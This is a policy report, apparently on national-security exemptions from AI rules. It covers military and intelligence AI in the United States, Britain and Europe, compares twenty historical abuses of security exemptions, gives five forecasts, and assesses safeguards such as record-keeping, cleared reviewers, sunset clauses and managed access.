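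AI's part in the strike is in doubt, though the strike itself and the deaths are not seriously disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, The Next Web reported Amodei as saying that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

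These accounts are partly compatible. If a database wrongly listed the school as a military building, software could rank it as a target without malfunctioning, and an officer could approve it without checking. Speed may have made that more likely. A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, although many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand. This doesn't show that people working without AI would have caught the mistake, since armies have struck the wrong buildings because of old intelligence before.

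The Pentagon holds the evidence that could settle the question: the date of the images, the system's ranking and the reasons for it, any warnings, and the time the approving officer spent on the target. It had released no findings by 26 November, nearly nine months after the war began. Investigators need time to interview witnesses and protect intelligence sources, but after an American aircraft destroyed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the Pentagon published a redacted report of about 3,000 pages within seven months. Amodei's answer also shows that a supplier may know little about how its product is used on a classified network, which further limits the supplier's value as a check.

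### AI in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies mostly use AI to read and connect information, some of which they buy. Data brokers sell location records, browsing histories and other data that phone apps and advertisers collect. The Supreme Court requires a warrant before the government can force a phone company to hand over a person's location history, and in June 2026 it extended this reasoning to records covering short periods. Agencies maintain that the rule does not apply when they buy similar data. Bloomberg reported that these purchases can yield valuable intelligence about foreign adversaries, terrorists and criminals, but also give agencies data about Americans.

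A 2024 policy calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data that agencies buy. A Just Security analyst objects that the policy does not list even location data as sensitive and lets each agency decide what is. Operators of the weapons plants also judged their own compliance. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2024 to prohibit many of these purchases, but the Senate did not take it up.

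Language models make this data more useful because they can process unsorted messages, posts and reports. Older tools linked files through a shared name or phone number. A model can sometimes identify an anonymous writer from style and content alone, and it can infer a person's politics from text that doesn't mention politics. It can also be wrong, and an analyst who fears missing a threat has a reason to act on a doubtful match.

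The same author's second article, Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, explains how models could weaken the rules on intercepted communications without breaking them:

- Agencies must normally delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years, unless a senior official finds an intelligence reason to keep it. A model can draft such reasons by the thousand, and the official's signature then means much less.
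- Reports hide an American's name behind a label, and an analyst who wants the name must file a request. A model that reads several reports together may work out who the person is, with no request and no obvious record.
- The search rules for Section 702 data depend on an analyst entering a name or other identifier. An analyst who asks a model who is organising a protest never has to enter one.

The third problem resembles the FBI filter that left no record of searches. That precedent makes the risk credible but doesn't show that agencies are using models this way, and the paper's argument is mostly about what the tools make possible. The surveillance court may have examined the matter, but any analysis is secret. Logs could fix part of the problem, since a system can record every question put to a model and every message the model retrieves. Oversight is weakest for collection abroad under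 the 1981 presidential order, where no court approves the rules and no regular public report gives figures.

### Britain

Britain also exempts its agencies from many civilian rules, but it has stronger outside review of surveillance than the United States has for collection abroad. Judicial commissioners approve warrants, another commissioner inspects the agencies, and a tribunal hears complaints from people who suspect an agency has spied on them.

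*Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published by Privacy International in November 2026, examines how British intelligence agencies use AI and which rules apply. The campaign group concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to search large stores of public and private data, and that the tools can likely map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It based these findings on leaks, procurement notices and officials' speeches, so they describe likely uses and can't show how often these occur. Funding is easier to trace, and in July 2025 the government gave its national security investment fund another £330 million over four years for technologies with civilian and security uses.

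Privacy International finds that UK intelligence agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. The Act focuses on how agencies acquire data, so a judge may approve the interception of a cable without considering the model an agency later trains on the intercepted data or the profiles it draws from that data. In 2024 Parliament created a lighter procedure for bulk datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, making it easier for agencies to obtain material for AI.

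Computer Weekly reported in 2025 that Brian Leveson, then the commissioner responsible for inspecting the agencies, said rapid developments, "especially in AI", were transforming public authorities. The commissioner's inspectors can enter the agencies and read their files. Privacy International therefore overstates the case somewhat when it concludes that the agencies use AI with "few guardrails or consequences", though its conclusion is fair about AI-specific rules.

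Oversight of Britain's armed forces is closer to the American model. According to The Cove, an Australian army website, a defence ministry policy of November 2024, JSP 936, requires "appropriate human oversight", and the ministry applies the policy itself. The word "appropriate" leaves British officials as much discretion as it leaves American ones. Unlike the United States, Britain has joined the treaty that requires weapons reviews, but its reviewers, like the American ones, are government officials. In the Geneva talks in September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", which is firmer but also undefined.

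### What Congress has proposed for 2027

The most detailed attempt to regulate American military AI by statute is in the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill. The Armed Services Committee finished the draft on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

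The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a defence secretary could no longer rewrite it in 90 days. It would also make the vague phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of its target selection data and logic. A central repository would record failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

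The records and the repository are probably the most valuable parts of the draft. If they had existed in February and covered software such as Maven, investigators of the Minab strike would have had a fixed set of data to ask for, and legislators would have known it existed. It therefore matters whether the draft's definitions would cover a tool that only recommends targets.

The draft is fairly permissive overall. It largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technologies. It omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, and its protections for Americans against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. It also assigns the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has asked to cut by two-thirds, which could leave too few staff to do it.

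The committee's text was only one stage of the bill, which was still open to additions after the November elections.

The Pentagon is building a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. A unified command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress, and the Senate draft would require a similar command. Under an internal memo obtained by Vincent, officials are to consult Congress on the command's powers by 31 December. According to the memo, if Congress does not pass legislation, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

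## What does the record predict for AI?

Current military AI is too new and too secret to have much of a record. The Pentagon has not published findings even on the strike in Minab. So a forecast of how governments will use the AI exemptions has to start from older exemptions, and it is only worth making if later events could prove it wrong.

### Twenty uses compared

The table classifies twenty uses of security exemptions since the 1940s. As before, "abuse" covers use for a wrong purpose, excessive use, use that outlasts the threat, and concealment. The last column gives the time from the start of the misuse until the practice ended or the rule changed, whichever came first, so it includes the years before any outsider knew.

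| Use | Exemption | Who decided | Outside review at the time | Abuse? | How it came to light | Years to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek junta, 1967 | Derogation | Government | International | Yes | Public from the start | 7 |
| Turkish detentions, 1990 | Derogation | Government | International | Yes | Victim's complaint | 7 |
| British detention of foreigners, 2001 | Derogation | Government and Parliament | Yes | Yes | Public from the start | 3 |
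| French emergency, 2015 | Derogation | Government and Parliament | Yes | In part | Public from the start | 2 |
| Turkish decrees, 2016 | Derogation | Government | Weak at home | Yes | Public from the start | Mostly uncorrected |
| NSA telegrams, 1940s | Scope exclusion | Executive | None | Yes | Press, then Congress | About 30 |
| NSA wiretaps without warrants, 2001 | Claimed presidential power | President | None | Yes | Press | 7 |
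| US telephone records, 2006 | Secret reading of a statute | Agency and secret court | Secret court | Yes | Leak | 9 |
| FBI searches, about 2016 | Exemption from individual court orders | FBI | Yes | Yes | Audit | 5 |
| Polish spyware, 2019 | Surveillance power | Government | Ineffective | Yes | Outside researchers | 3 |
| Soviet germ weapons, 1970s | Permitted purpose | Government | None | Yes | Defectors | About 20 |
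| US copy of a germ bomb, disclosed 2001 | Permitted purpose | Executive | None | Disputed | Press | No change |
| Moscow siege gas, 2002 | Permitted purpose | Government | None | Disputed | Hostages' deaths | 19 |
| North Korea's exit, 2003 | Withdrawal clause | Government | Yes, until it left | Yes | Inspectors | Uncorrected |
| Landmine exits, 2025 | Withdrawal clause | Governments and parliaments | Parliamentary votes | No | Public from the start | – |
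| US weapons plants' waste, 1976 | Claimed scope exclusion | Operating agency | None | Yes | Agency's admission, then a lawsuit | 8 |
| US naval reactors, 1955 | Self-regulation | Navy | Partial | None known | – | – |
| Russian transit limits, 2016 | Trade exception | Government | Yes | Not found | Public from the start | – |
| Saudi piracy, 2017 | Trade exception | Government | Yes | Yes | Public from the start | 4 |
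| US metal tariffs, 2018 | Trade exception | President | Yes | Yes | Public from the start | Uncorrected |

Some of these cases were corrections only in a loose sense. The ruling against the Greek junta did not bring it down, France moved its main emergency powers into ordinary law, and Russia never opened its military laboratories.

In all twenty cases, the government or agency that wanted the exemption made the first decision to use it, so who made that decision can't explain why only some uses went wrong.

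How abuses were discovered varies more. Fifteen uses were abusive at least in part, and nine of those were hidden at first. Auditors or inspectors exposed two of the nine (the FBI's searches and North Korea's plutonium), and in both cases they already had a right to read records or take samples. Most of the others surfaced through the press, a leak, defectors, a victim or outside researchers.

Hidden abuses also lasted longer than public ones. Eight of the nine eventually ended or led to a new rule, after a median of seven and a half years. For the four public abuses that ended, the median was three and a half years. Publicity did not always end an abuse, since Türkiye never reinstated most of its dismissed officials and the United States kept its tariffs.

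### How much weight the cases can bear

We can't estimate the rate of abuse from the fifteen abuses in these twenty cases, because exposed cases are not a random sample. Eight of the twenty are American. The recorded delays are probably too short, because the table omits abuses that nobody has discovered. The share that auditors found may also be too low, since an inspector who fixes a problem in secret leaves no public trace.

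The delays also depend on coding choices. Counting from discovery instead of from the start would cut the delay for the telephone records from nine years to two. So the table supports rough conclusions, such as that hidden abuses tend to last for years, but not fine comparisons between types of exemption.

Current AI practice is no easier to observe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) excludes defence and security because the rules there are often unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell whether a rule is unpublished or does not exist.

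### Five predictions

The percentages below are judgements, not calculations.

| Prediction | Confidence | Supporting cases | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread: by the end of 2030, an EU government will publicly rely on the AI Act's security exemption for AI that its police or border guards use | 70% | French emergency, FBI searches | No such claim in a court case, official reply or published decision |
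| Relabelling: by the end of 2030, a court, auditor or regulator in a democracy will find that an agency used a security label to keep a mixed-use AI system out of civilian rules | 65% | Weapons plants, Saudi piracy, metal tariffs | No such finding |
| Discovery: most misuses of exempt AI that become public by the end of 2032 will first surface through leaks, lawsuits, accidents, victims or outside research | 80% | Seven of the nine hidden abuses | Official audits or inspections reveal at least half |
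| Delay: most secret misuses corrected by the end of 2035 will have lasted more than three years | 70% | Seven of the eight hidden abuses that ended | At least half end within three years |
| Exit: no state will leave the Council of Europe's AI convention on security grounds by the end of 2035 | 95% | Landmine exits, North Korea, Soviet germ weapons | One state does |

Some governments have already extended national security claims to ordinary software. *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026) reports that Serbia's equality commissioner asked to see the algorithm behind a 2021 law on welfare benefits, and the government refused on national security grounds. France allowed algorithmic surveillance for terrorism in a 2015 law and extended it to foreign interference in 2024. In *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian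 Life* (Besliu, 2026), Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that agencies routinely use tools for detecting terrorists against street activism. *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (Mackler, 2026) argues that powers the US government gained after 2001 spread in much the same way, starting with immigrants.

Hungary is the main reason for not going above 70 per cent. According to Prabu and Wisniak, it criminalised taking part in Pride events and used face recognition on protesters, which may breach the AI Act, but it has not invoked the security exemption. A government willing to break the Act openly, or able to use its exceptions for police, may never need the exemption. A secret claim would not count either. The campaign group Statewatch lists possible uses of AI, such as assigning asylum seekers to detention centres, but knew of no authority using it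 in these ways.

The best evidence on relabelling comes from a civilian category, so it is only an analogy. US agencies must take extra precautions with "high-impact" AI, but their own officials may decide that a system presumed to be high-impact is not. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that officials had listed as high-impact, and 46 that they had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The department says ELITE only produces standardised addresses. Yet *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites reports and officers' testimony that ICE uses it to map potential deportation targets and find "target rich" areas. *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted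 Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) adds that the government never published the legally required privacy assessment for the tool.

This doesn't prove that the department chose the label to escape the precautions. An address tool that is harmless in one office could be decisive in another. But the officials who benefit from the label also choose it, as they did at the weapons plants. The prediction is at only 65 per cent because the practice must occur and also be confirmed by an official finding, which a security label makes harder to reach.

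Lawsuits already reveal a good deal about government AI. According to Mackler, records from one suit showed that ICE ran about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed 23. The inventory also deliberately omits AI in DHS's intelligence units and national security systems (DHS 2024). *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle 2026) reports that another suit produced more than 400 pages of military AI contracts. An audit by DHS's inspector general also found that the department had not done enough to show that its AI met the rules. That audit covered programmes under civilian rules, though, and fewer outsiders review intelligence systems.

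Correction can take years, even for a welfare program. Spain's BOSCO software decides who gets help with electricity bills. Civio (2025), a Spanish watchdog, asked for the source code in 2018, and the Supreme Court ordered its release in September 2025, rejecting national security as an absolute limit on access. At the end of that year, more than seven years after its request, Civio still did not have the code. Prabu and Wisniak write that the government had refused on security grounds, but FSFE (2026), a free-software group, reports that the first refusal cited intellectual property and personal data, so security was apparently one argument among several.

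The threshold for delay is three years, well below the historical median, because a 2035 cut-off excludes the slowest corrections. European courts also have little to rule on yet, since the AI Act takes full effect only in 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025).

The prediction about exits is the most likely to be right but the least informative, particularly if few states ever join the convention. It is based on the weapons treaties. Poland and its neighbours left a treaty that had no exception for defence, while the Soviet Union stayed in one whose exemption nobody could check. A government that can exempt its army and spies and remain a member has little reason to leave.

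### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Civilians and soldiers now use the same commercial models. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes how three chatbots came to share one military website. The Soviet Union needed buildings, staff and freezers to turn vaccine research into weapons research, whereas an agency can put a model to a new use by giving someone else a login. This makes spread and relabelling more likely than the older cases suggest. But sharing a model also lets millions of civilian users and independent researchers find faults in it, which outsiders could not do for a Soviet laboratory.

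Software is also easy to copy and hard to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium, and chemical inspectors could count shells. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so an inventory shows nothing missing, and the model file does not show what users asked it to do. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that weak testing and too much trust in AI outputs make failures harder to notice in the field. All of this makes late discovery and discovery by leak more likely, since leakers can easily copy files too. However, software fixes can work quickly. The FBI's count of searches fell steeply within about a year of its 2021 changes, which is faster than anyone could clean up a plutonium plant.

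Private firms hold much of the knowledge about how AI systems work, which both helps and hinders outside scrutiny. Their engineers are potential witnesses, and the EU's Court of Justice was able to rule on national security measures because companies were involved. But commercial secrecy gives officials a second reason to refuse disclosure, as in the Spanish case, and firms can be as unwilling to talk as governments. When Besliu asked the German defence company HENSOLDT about an EU-funded military AI project, it referred her to the project's coordinator and the EU. On balance, this favours lawsuits and leaks over audits.

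The speed of change is harder to assess. Governments took 19 years to tighten the chemical treaty's police exemption. By contrast, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that the department had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models in little more than six months, and that the leading model changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). France's arms agency is rewriting its contract clauses so that its systems can take in AI from start-ups (La Lettre, *French military toughens procurement rules to speed shift to AI*, 2026).

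If a reviewer arrives seven years late, the system that caused the harm will already have been replaced. Fast replacement could shorten some misuses by accident, which is another reason to keep confidence in the prediction about delay at 70 per cent. But an agency that uses one model to search for journalists can do the same with the next, and evidence about the first may be lost when it is replaced.

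### Will civilian rules reach military AI anyway?

All five predictions would matter less if exempt AI followed civilian rules in practice, and there are good reasons to think much of it will. Vogiatzoglou argues that suppliers may not find a separate version for security agencies worth the cost. They would gain little, because the Act's requirements on accuracy, robustness and security are fairly basic and already have many exceptions for police. EU-funded security research must also follow EU law. She suspects the exemption may be more of a "power play" than something agencies use.

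Cheverton (2025), in *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense*, a paper for the Atlantic Council, reaches a similar view from the military side. She spent fifteen years at Britain's defence ministry, and the AI company PrimerAI sponsored the paper. She describes three routes by which civilian rules affect armed forces:

- They shape which products companies build and which skills and data are on the market.
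- Judges who interpret civilian law may limit what agencies can do at home, or make them liable for harm.
- Compliance costs money, and suppliers pass the cost on.

Cheverton sees this mostly as a danger to military capability, so she is not trying to reassure critics of the exemption. Her agreement with Vogiatzoglou is more telling for that reason. The AI Act's structure supports them both, because it has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, such as those from OpenAI, Google and Mistral. A company that sells such a model in Europe must meet that chapter's duties even if an army is among its customers.

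American procurement partly supports this. The Pentagon uses commercial models on both classified and unclassified networks instead of building its own. Separation from the civilian market also slows the people who do the work. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, which lacked the tools for building agents.

But the Pentagon has also sought special versions. In July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for military prototypes. In a later contract document, it asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", as Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer first told Biddle's publication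 that the document was the signed version, then asked it to disregard the answer. Whether or not the signed contract contained the wording, the request shows that a military customer wanted a model that behaved differently and could pay for it.

Vogiatzoglou's economic argument is therefore weaker for general-purpose models than for specialised products. A supplier can adjust its existing model instead of building a second product. European governments are also paying for dedicated systems. Mistral joined Thales and Safran in Arcadia, a French military AI programme, but La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the programme failed to win EU funding. The EU's defence fund did give €18 million to FaRADAI, which develops AI for military settings with little data. Such projects must follow EU law until their funding ends, but Besliu found that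 no EU institution can track the systems afterwards.

Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence AI already has to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". This is a fair answer to the concern that the exemption leaves defence AI without rules, but these standards, like the civilian ones, mostly concern whether a system works. An agency could still use an accurate, secure and well-documented model to look for journalists in a crowd. When a supplier tried to restrict uses by contract, the Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes" and replaced the supplier.

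The spillover argument gives good reason to expect fewer badly built systems than the exemptions would permit, but much weaker reason to expect less misuse. European purchases after 2028 will provide a better test. Vogiatzoglou doubted that a separate market for adjusted versions would be profitable. If Europe's armies and intelligence services mostly buy the same compliant versions as the police, she will have been right, and suppliers will have little reason to relabel their products. If they mostly buy adjusted versions under separate contracts, the exemption will have created a profitable market for them.

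## Which design features have limited abuse?

If secret misuse tends to last for years, drafters need features that prevent it or expose it sooner. Governments have tried nine such features, and the evidence for them is uneven. Nobody has tested any of them experimentally, and governments that accept strict conditions may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. Comparisons within one agency or one treaty are therefore stronger evidence than comparisons between countries.

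### Narrow purposes and a core that is never exempt

An exemption can cover a use instead of an agency, and end automatically when the use changes, as the AI Act's does.

The American waste rulings are the best evidence that a narrow exemption helps. Once the Department of Energy had to justify its exceptions one requirement at a time, outsiders could enforce the rest of the law. Even the secret base in Nevada had to let in environmental inspectors, because its exemption covered only disclosure. Automatic return, where the ordinary rules apply again once the use changes, has a much worse record. The FBI never sought any of the court orders that Congress began requiring in 2018 for certain criminal searches. The evidence for narrow exemptions is moderate. The evidence for automatic return is weak, unless the change of use leaves a record that someone else will read.

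Duties that no exemption can remove have helped judges more than they have restrained governments. Because no emergency excuses torture, the European institutions could condemn it in Greece and Türkiye regardless of their view of the emergencies there. But autocracies have violated these protected rights more while derogations were in force than at other times.

A core of procedural safeguards that always apply looks more promising. The Inter-American court insists that a detainee can always reach a judge, and the European court was more lenient towards detention in Northern Ireland partly because detainees could see a lawyer. A lawyer needs no access to state secrets to notice that a prisoner can't move his hands. The evidence comes from only a few cases, but these safeguards place little burden on a security service.

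### Notices, records and statistics

Notification has the weakest evidence of the three features. Governments that file derogation notices set end dates more often, but they may have planned to do so anyway, and most governments in an emergency file no notice.

The evidence for keeping records is much better. Auditors found the FBI's improper searches by reading its logs, but for years they missed the searches analysts made through a filter that kept no log. Because the staff, data and auditors were the same in both cases, this unusually clean comparison is strong evidence that records expose misuse.

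Records may also prevent misuse, but this is less certain. Searches fell steeply after the FBI changed its own software and approval rules, so the Brennan Center goes too far in arguing that internal recordkeeping, audits and reports have "consistently failed to rein in violations" of the surveillance rules. Its objection that the executive branch now mostly checks itself is stronger, because the administration has weakened the outside bodies that used to read the records.

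Published statistics let outsiders follow a trend without seeing any secret case. They are good at getting legislators' attention, but they don't detect abuse well. The American government began publishing the FBI's search totals only in 2022, and their size became a major argument for the reforms of 2024. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told CyberScoop that the drop in searches was the most significant effect of those reforms. A critic in the same article replied that the count depends on the FBI logging its searches properly, and the unlogged filter supports his point. A total also can't show whether the searches were proper, since five thousand searches could include fifty on journalists.

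### Equivalent duties inside the exempt sector

A law can exempt an agency from the civilian regulator but still require it to meet the same standard. Britain's Ministry of Defence has long aimed for this in safety. Where the law exempts it, its own arrangements are supposed to be at least as good, as far as reasonably practicable.

In 2010 Britain's Ministry of Defence set up a separate Military Aviation Authority, so that the officers who bought and flew aircraft no longer judged their safety. This followed the loss of a Nimrod surveillance aircraft in September 2006, which caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the disaster and reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case, the document meant to prove it safe to fly, was "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people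 who prepared it had assumed that an aircraft with a long safe record must be safe.

Equivalent duties worked at the American Navy's reactors, where the enforcer had real authority and a secure job, and failed at the weapons plants, where the enforcer also had to meet a production target. A handful of programmes is too little evidence to establish firmly that the enforcer's position explains the difference. Duties that exist only in executive policy are also easy to cancel. For example, NSPM-11 withdrew the 2024 checks on high-impact AI before any replacement was ready.

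### Reviewers who can see the secrets

Britain, the Netherlands, Canada and the United States all have reviewers with security clearances, but with very different powers.

| Body | What it can see | Can it stop an operation? | Security of tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: judicial commissioners | Warrant applications and, through inspectors, the agencies' files | Yes, by refusing a warrant | Three-year renewable terms; removal normally needs a vote in both Houses of Parliament |
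| Netherlands: TIB, which checks requests in advance | The minister's approval and the reasons for it | Yes | Six-year terms; dismissal only on grounds set by law |
| Netherlands: CTIVD, which supervises operations | The agencies' systems, directly | In some cyber operations since 2024, and when it upholds a complaint | Six-year terms; dismissal only on grounds set by law |
| Canada: Intelligence Commissioner | The material the minister relied on | Yes, for the types of activity that need the commissioner's approval | Terms of up to five years; removal only for cause |
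| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Nearly everything except cabinet secrets | No | Terms of up to five years; removal only for cause |
| United States: Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | Executive records relevant to counter-terrorism | No | Six-year terms, but the president can currently dismiss members at will |

The power to stop an operation is useful only if the reviewer knows what the agency is doing. British judicial commissioners approved MI5's warrants on the understanding that it stored intercepted material lawfully. In 2019 MI5 told them that it had not been doing so, although some of its staff had known for years. In 2023 the tribunal that hears complaints against the intelligence agencies found serious failings going back to late 2014.

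A reviewer with no such power can still do a lot to limit abuse if a court reads its reports. In Canada, the predecessor of the present review agency mentioned in an annual report that the intelligence service was storing data about people who posed no threat. A federal judge who had been approving the service's warrants learned of the ten-year programme from that report, and ruled in 2016 that the service had kept the data illegally.

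In 2022, after a complaint from the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, the Dutch supervisor used its binding power to order the two intelligence services to destroy five bulk datasets that they had kept too long. The services had complained that advance approval was too slow for pursuing hackers who change servers from day to day. A law that took effect in 2024 therefore moved some checks from the approval stage to supervision during the operation, and let the supervisor order a halt. Bert Hubert, a member of the approval body, had resigned over the plan. His objection had merit, because a halt comes after the intrusion has begun, but a supervisor who watches the operation may notice things that would not appear in any application.

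The American board lost its quorum in January 2025 because its members lacked secure tenure. The Record's *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules* describes it as an independent panel, and it has done useful work. Its January 2014 report on bulk telephone records came out almost two years before the collection stopped, in November 2015. In 2023 its three Democratic members outvoted their two colleagues to recommend requiring court approval for searches for Americans' data. President Trump dismissed those three, leaving only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

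Two of the three dismissed members sued, and a federal judge ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were void, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025). He wrote that dismissal at will would leave members "beholden to the very authority" they oversee. The government appealed, and in July the D.C. Circuit temporarily let the dismissals stand in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The court reasoned that the statute does not limit removal and that the board only analyses and advises. It then put the appeal on hold pending a Supreme Court case about another agency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

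The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Reshapes Independent Agency Removals, Carves Out Fed* (2026) explains that the president may now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, because they exercise executive power. The court left room for protecting offices that exercise none. An advisory board might qualify, but its members would still have to show that a statute implies protection from dismissal without mentioning it. The appeal was still undecided in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the members. The ruling also gives American drafters an awkward choice between letting reviewers stop operations and protecting them from dismissal. A reviewer who can stop operations probably exercises executive power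 and so is easy to dismiss, unless the reviewer is a judge.

PCLOB still publishes reports, although its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) lists Williams as the only member. In Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026), a spokesperson said that rules the full board adopted in October 2024 allow staff reports. Senator Ron Wyden dismissed the report as the work of a Trump appointee, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026) describes it as making a strong case for renewing the power. Earlier boards also found the power valuable, so that conclusion may well be right, but the board now has no other member who could write a dissent.

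A president can get this result without dismissing anyone. The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) reported that departures had reduced the board to one member, with a planned report on surveillance abroad unfinished. Empty seats have since disabled the nuclear safety board too. There is fairly strong evidence that reviewers with security clearances find abuses, but they survive a hostile government only if the law protects their jobs and ensures that empty seats are filled.

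### Do sunset clauses end powers?

Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains that an end date makes a national security power easier to end in the United States. To end a permanent power, Congress must pass a repeal that the president will probably veto, so opponents need two-thirds of both chambers. If the power has an end date, opponents only need to prevent a majority for renewal, and the government has to explain why the power should continue.

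Lauenroth contrasts the surveillance law with two authorisations for war that had no end date. Presidents have used the 2001 authorisation, passed after the 11 September attacks, against the Islamic State, which did not then exist in its later form. The 2002 authorisation, for the war in Iraq, stayed in force until Congress repealed it in December 2025, fourteen years after American troops withdrew.

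British experience with sunset clauses is less encouraging. Parliament had to renew the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects, but University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* found that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in the 2003 debate, one of them the minister. Thirteen members of the House of Commons attended the first debate on renewing control orders in 2006. The rules often limit such debates to an hour and a half. In October 2016, without debate, the Commons approved another five years of the powers that had replaced control orders, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (2016). None of these powers ended because its time ran out. Judges ended the detention power, and a new government replaced control orders. A "temporary" anti-terrorism law from 1974 lasted through renewals and re-enactments until a permanent one replaced it in 2001.

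In *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016) also thought that a sunset clause and the review attached to it were unlikely to change much in Australia, where the intelligence service's powers to question and detain people were due to lapse in 2018. They were about half right. Parliament extended the powers, but in 2020 it repealed the power to detain, as an independent reviewer with access to secret material had recommended, and widened the power to question. The service had never used the detention power.

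The powers that lapsed were mostly ones the agencies could do without. The American power to collect business records expired in 2020, after the NSA had stopped using it for its best-known purpose. Section 702, which the agencies value far more, lapsed in June 2026, but the lapse did not stop any collection.

Some critics go further and argue that end dates do harm, because legislators grant wider powers when they think the grant is temporary and then renew them out of habit. Lauenroth replies that this mistakes correlation for cause, since frightened legislatures pass broad laws with or without an end date. Neither side can show what the same legislature would have done otherwise. The cases support a more modest use for sunset clauses, which seldom end a power that an agency wants but give legislators a regular chance to amend it. The 2024 renewal, for example, brought real changes. Sunset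 clauses work better where an outsider has already told the legislature what went wrong.

### Managed access, step by step

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets out managed access in most detail for challenge inspections. The procedure appears in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

1. The accusing state names the site and the suspected breach. The host learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach its border.
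2. The host accepts the boundary that the accuser has drawn around the site or proposes another, which must contain all of the first. It has to bring the team to the site within 36 hours of its arrival in the country.
3. The two sides may argue about the boundary for another 72 hours. If they can't agree, the host's version stands. Meanwhile, the host logs the vehicles that leave, and the inspectors may check them, except for private cars.
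4. The host must let the team inside no later than 108 hours after its arrival in the country.
5. Inside, the host may lock away papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit the chemical tests to whether listed substances are present. It may also offer a share of the buildings, but the inspectors choose which ones.
6. For anything it hides, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that the hidden thing is unrelated to the accusation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the door.
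7. The team has 84 hours to inspect, unless the host agrees to more. Its report covers what it found and how far the host cooperated.

The whole visit can take eight days. The host has an explicit right to protect national security but may not use it to conceal a breach. A missile laboratory can cover its guidance systems and lose nothing, provided it opens its chemical store. If it covers the store too, it has to find another way to answer the accusation, and any failure to do so will appear in the inspection report.

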